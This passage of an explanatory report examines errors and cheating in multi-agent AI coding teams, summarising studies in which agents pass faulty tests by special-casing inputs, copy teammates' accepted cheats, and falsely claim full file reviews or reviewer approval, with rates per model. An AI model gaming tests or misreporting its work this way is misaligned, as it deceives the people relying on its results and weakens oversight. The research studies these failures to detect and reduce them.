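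That guide also advises against telling Opus 5 to use workers to check its code. The model already checks its own work, and Anthropic found that removing these instructions saved tokens without lowering quality. Cohere's checking and three-stage prompts both contain such instructions, so a user who copied the prompts for Opus 5 would probably spend tokens on duplicate checks.

Anthropic sells the models, and its descriptions include no worker counts or scores. They are still a reason not to infer much about Opus 5 from Opus 4.7's reluctance. Opus 5.5 can run a team when told to, as it did in the Vals AI tests, but its teams showed no statistically significant gain there.

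Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that Fable 5 is much more dependable at starting parallel workers and keeping them going. Fable 5.1 often stops to wait for its workers even when it could continue. Anthropic found that letting it keep working reduced the average time for coding tasks, with similar quality and cost. Minimally prompted Sol leads also saved time this way, but scored about 6 points lower.

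*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Barry Zhang, Tianyi Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Anthropic also used an early version of Fable 5.2, with one lead and 999 helpers. The team produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. It used a third as many output tokens as an earlier team of dozens of agents that had a researcher's direction and a purpose-built platform. Some of that reduction came from starting with 47 lemmas that the earlier team had proved. The run doesn't show how readily Fable 5.2 delegates, because the researchers set the number of helpers and told the lead to divide the work among them.

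## Errors and cheating in agent teams, which the study did not measure

Samway and colleagues say they did not evaluate the safety of their teams. They warn that a team of well-behaved agents may still not behave as intended, that errors can pass from agent to agent through delegation, and that agents may start communicating in ways people find hard to audit. They ask other researchers to work on these problems.

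The teams in Cohere's study show how errors and cheating could both arise. A worker can follow its assignment faithfully and still break a rule that only the lead has read, so a team could misbehave even if neither agent did.

Errors can spread because the lead sees only a worker's report and decides what to recheck. An error lowered the score if it reached the finished program and a hidden test covered it, so the reported rewards already reflect the effect of some errors. But they don't measure how many errors the workers passed on or how many the lead caught.

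The difficulty for an auditor would be the volume of the agents' messages, since Samway and colleagues don't mention the agents writing in any private code. In one pass through the benchmark, three-stage teams using a single GPT-5.6 model sent about 2,200 to 3,400 messages, and teams with sixteen planners produced about 15 million characters of reports.

### ProgramBench's rules against cheating

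Samway and colleagues don't report that any runs were disqualified for breaking ProgramBench's rules against copying the original program or taking it apart. They also don't say whether they used the automated judge they warn about in their instructions.

The benchmark doesn't rely heavily on AI judges. Yang and colleagues tried them when they gave agents internet access. Nine judges read each run, and a majority decided whether the agent had cheated. For the three models that cheated most, the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had read the source code of libraries already on the machine, but not of the program itself. Five judges called this cheating and four didn't.

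Yang and colleagues chose to prevent cheating instead. They cut off internet access, so agents can't look up source code online, which accounted for 79% to 95% of the flagged runs of those three models. Agents can run the original program but can't read its file, and the scoring system deletes any copy of it before the tests start. If Samway and colleagues kept these safeguards, copying is unlikely to have raised their scores much. The ban on tracing tools, which record a running program's calls to the operating system, seems to rely only on agents following the instructions.

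No safeguard can stop a model from remembering source code it saw in training. Yang and colleagues tested for this indirectly by making agents use a different programming language from the original code. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored lower, which is consistent with their having relied partly on memory, but three GPT models each scored 4.2% higher. GPT-5.6 agents write mostly in Python, while the originals are mostly in Rust, Go, C or C++, so the agents could rarely have copied the code line by line.

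### How cheating spread in Vaid's experiments

The Cohere study has no data on whether one agent's cheating leads others to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, with the design and predictions of each fixed in advance. Most of the agents were GPT-5.6 Luna at medium effort, the same model and setting as Cohere's cheap workers.

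Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem with visible tests, one of which required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. Suppose the task is to add two numbers, and the faulty test requires 2 + 2 to equal 5. An honest agent submits a correct program that fails the test, or reports the fault, while a cheating agent adds a line that returns 5 whenever both inputs are 2. Vaid prohibited this in the instructions and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

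Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code their teammates submitted in the previous round. The system labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest work.

| What Luna agents had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No record, working alone | 7% |
| An empty record, in a team's first round | 33% |
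| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, judged by an AI reviewer that rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The 33% in the first round cheated before they had seen another agent do it. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

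The contrast between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. Those agents worked in live teams, and some problems may lead to more cheating than others. A team with such a problem would have both more cheats in its record and more agents inclined to cheat anyway. Vaid planted the record in a cleaner experiment, and the effect was still very large. Adding one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% for Luna and from 17% to 58% for Terra.

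Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may take the "accepted" label as permission, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The record also gives them a working method, which would explain why many agents copied cheats that the system had rejected.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, unlabelled, and one planted agent cheated in every round. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest, although differences between problems could account for part of that gap.

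Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the networks to 12%. They worked less well once the system had accepted a cheat. In one team experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning about an accepted cheat, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

These rates are high, but Vaid designed the tasks so that agents could pass only by cheating. The experiments don't show how often agents face such tasks in ordinary work. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

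### Mawer's 200 runs without a copied cheat

In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) looked for the same effect in a more ordinary setting and didn't find it. Mawer ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, 200 times on a small library for an online shop, each time with a single agent that had to fix a failing test. Two tests required a function to add 15% tax, but a third required it to turn 100 into 116. Without changing the tests, an agent could pass all three only by writing a special case for 100.

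In 80 of the 200 runs, the project already contained a special case for another input, with a comment saying that someone had approved it. None of the agents in those runs removed it, and no agent in any of the 200 runs added a special case for the input 100.

With no copies in 80 runs, the true rate of copying in this setting is probably below about 4%. The failure to remove the old code is harder to interpret. An agent asked to fix one test has good reason to leave other code alone, but a shortcut can then remain in a project long after someone approves it.

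The choice of models may explain much of the disagreement with Vaid. Mawer used Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The only Claude model in Vaid's experiments, Opus 5.5, never cheated either, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that another Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats from a teammate's code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

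The agents also saw different examples. Vaid's agents could read a current teammate's working cheat for the exact problem they were solving. Mawer's agents saw an old special case for a different number and would have had to adapt the idea to their own problem. Running Luna on Mawer's project, or Haiku 5.5 on Vaid's problems, would help show whether the model or the setting matters more.

### A lead with cheap planners

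A Cohere planning team lacks most of the conditions that triggered cheating in Vaid's experiments. Its agents can't see the tests, and nothing labels their work as accepted. The lead should also receive findings from its planners rather than code to copy.

In Vaid's closest experiment, one agent left written notes for a new agent, which then worked on a different problem. The new agent cheated 39% of the time if the first had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% otherwise. When a single agent continued to the second problem in the same conversation, it cheated 70% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat, and 32% otherwise. Little of the effect therefore carried over through written notes. The 94% figure is a poor guide to how a Sol lead would respond to reports from Luna planners.

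A planner that is inclined to cheat can still pass a cheat to the coder through its plan. Hu and colleagues trained small models in a setting that rewarded cheating, then had them write plans for ordinary coding agents. Some of the coders, including models much stronger than the planners, followed those plans and cheated. With an ordinary planner, coders cheated on at most about 1% of problems. The researchers didn't test Sol or Luna, but their result suggests that cheap planners aren't especially dangerous unless their training has taught them to cheat.

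Coding teams are more exposed to errors and cheating because the lead has to combine code that others wrote. Hu and colleagues found that a cheat could survive when an honest agent merged several submissions, mainly when no honest submission had passed the flawed test. Having an agent review the code let fewer cheats through, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

A more ordinary risk for planning teams is that a worker's report leaves out what the worker didn't do. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files that fit in their context windows. Nouha Dziri co-wrote both this study and Cohere's. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent saw at least one line found only in that file, then compared the record of each run with the agent's final report.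 The table shows what the GPT-5.6 models did in 100 runs each.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted missing some | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |

The last column counts only false claims. Sol was more thorough than Luna, but when a review was incomplete, its report was misleading about as often (95% of the time for Sol and 96% for Luna). Replacing Luna planners with Sol might therefore leave fewer gaps without making the remaining ones easier to spot.

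Across all twelve models, agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to use workers, the teams opened more files, but most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. The researchers cite Anthropic's own account that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

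Serious cases seem to be much rarer in everyday use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. Some agents falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work. The 2% figure is a share of all sessions and covers only severe cases, so it doesn't contradict the much higher rates among incomplete reviews.

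A Luna planner investigating jq's error messages might try six kinds of damaged file and report that it has covered every kind. The Sol lead could rerun those six commands and find every result correct, yet have no reason to try a seventh. Cohere's instruction to ask planners for evidence helps only if the planners report it fully. The harness already has each planner's commands, so it could attach a list of them to each report. The lead could then compare what a planner claims to have covered with what it ran, though Samway and colleagues didn't test this.
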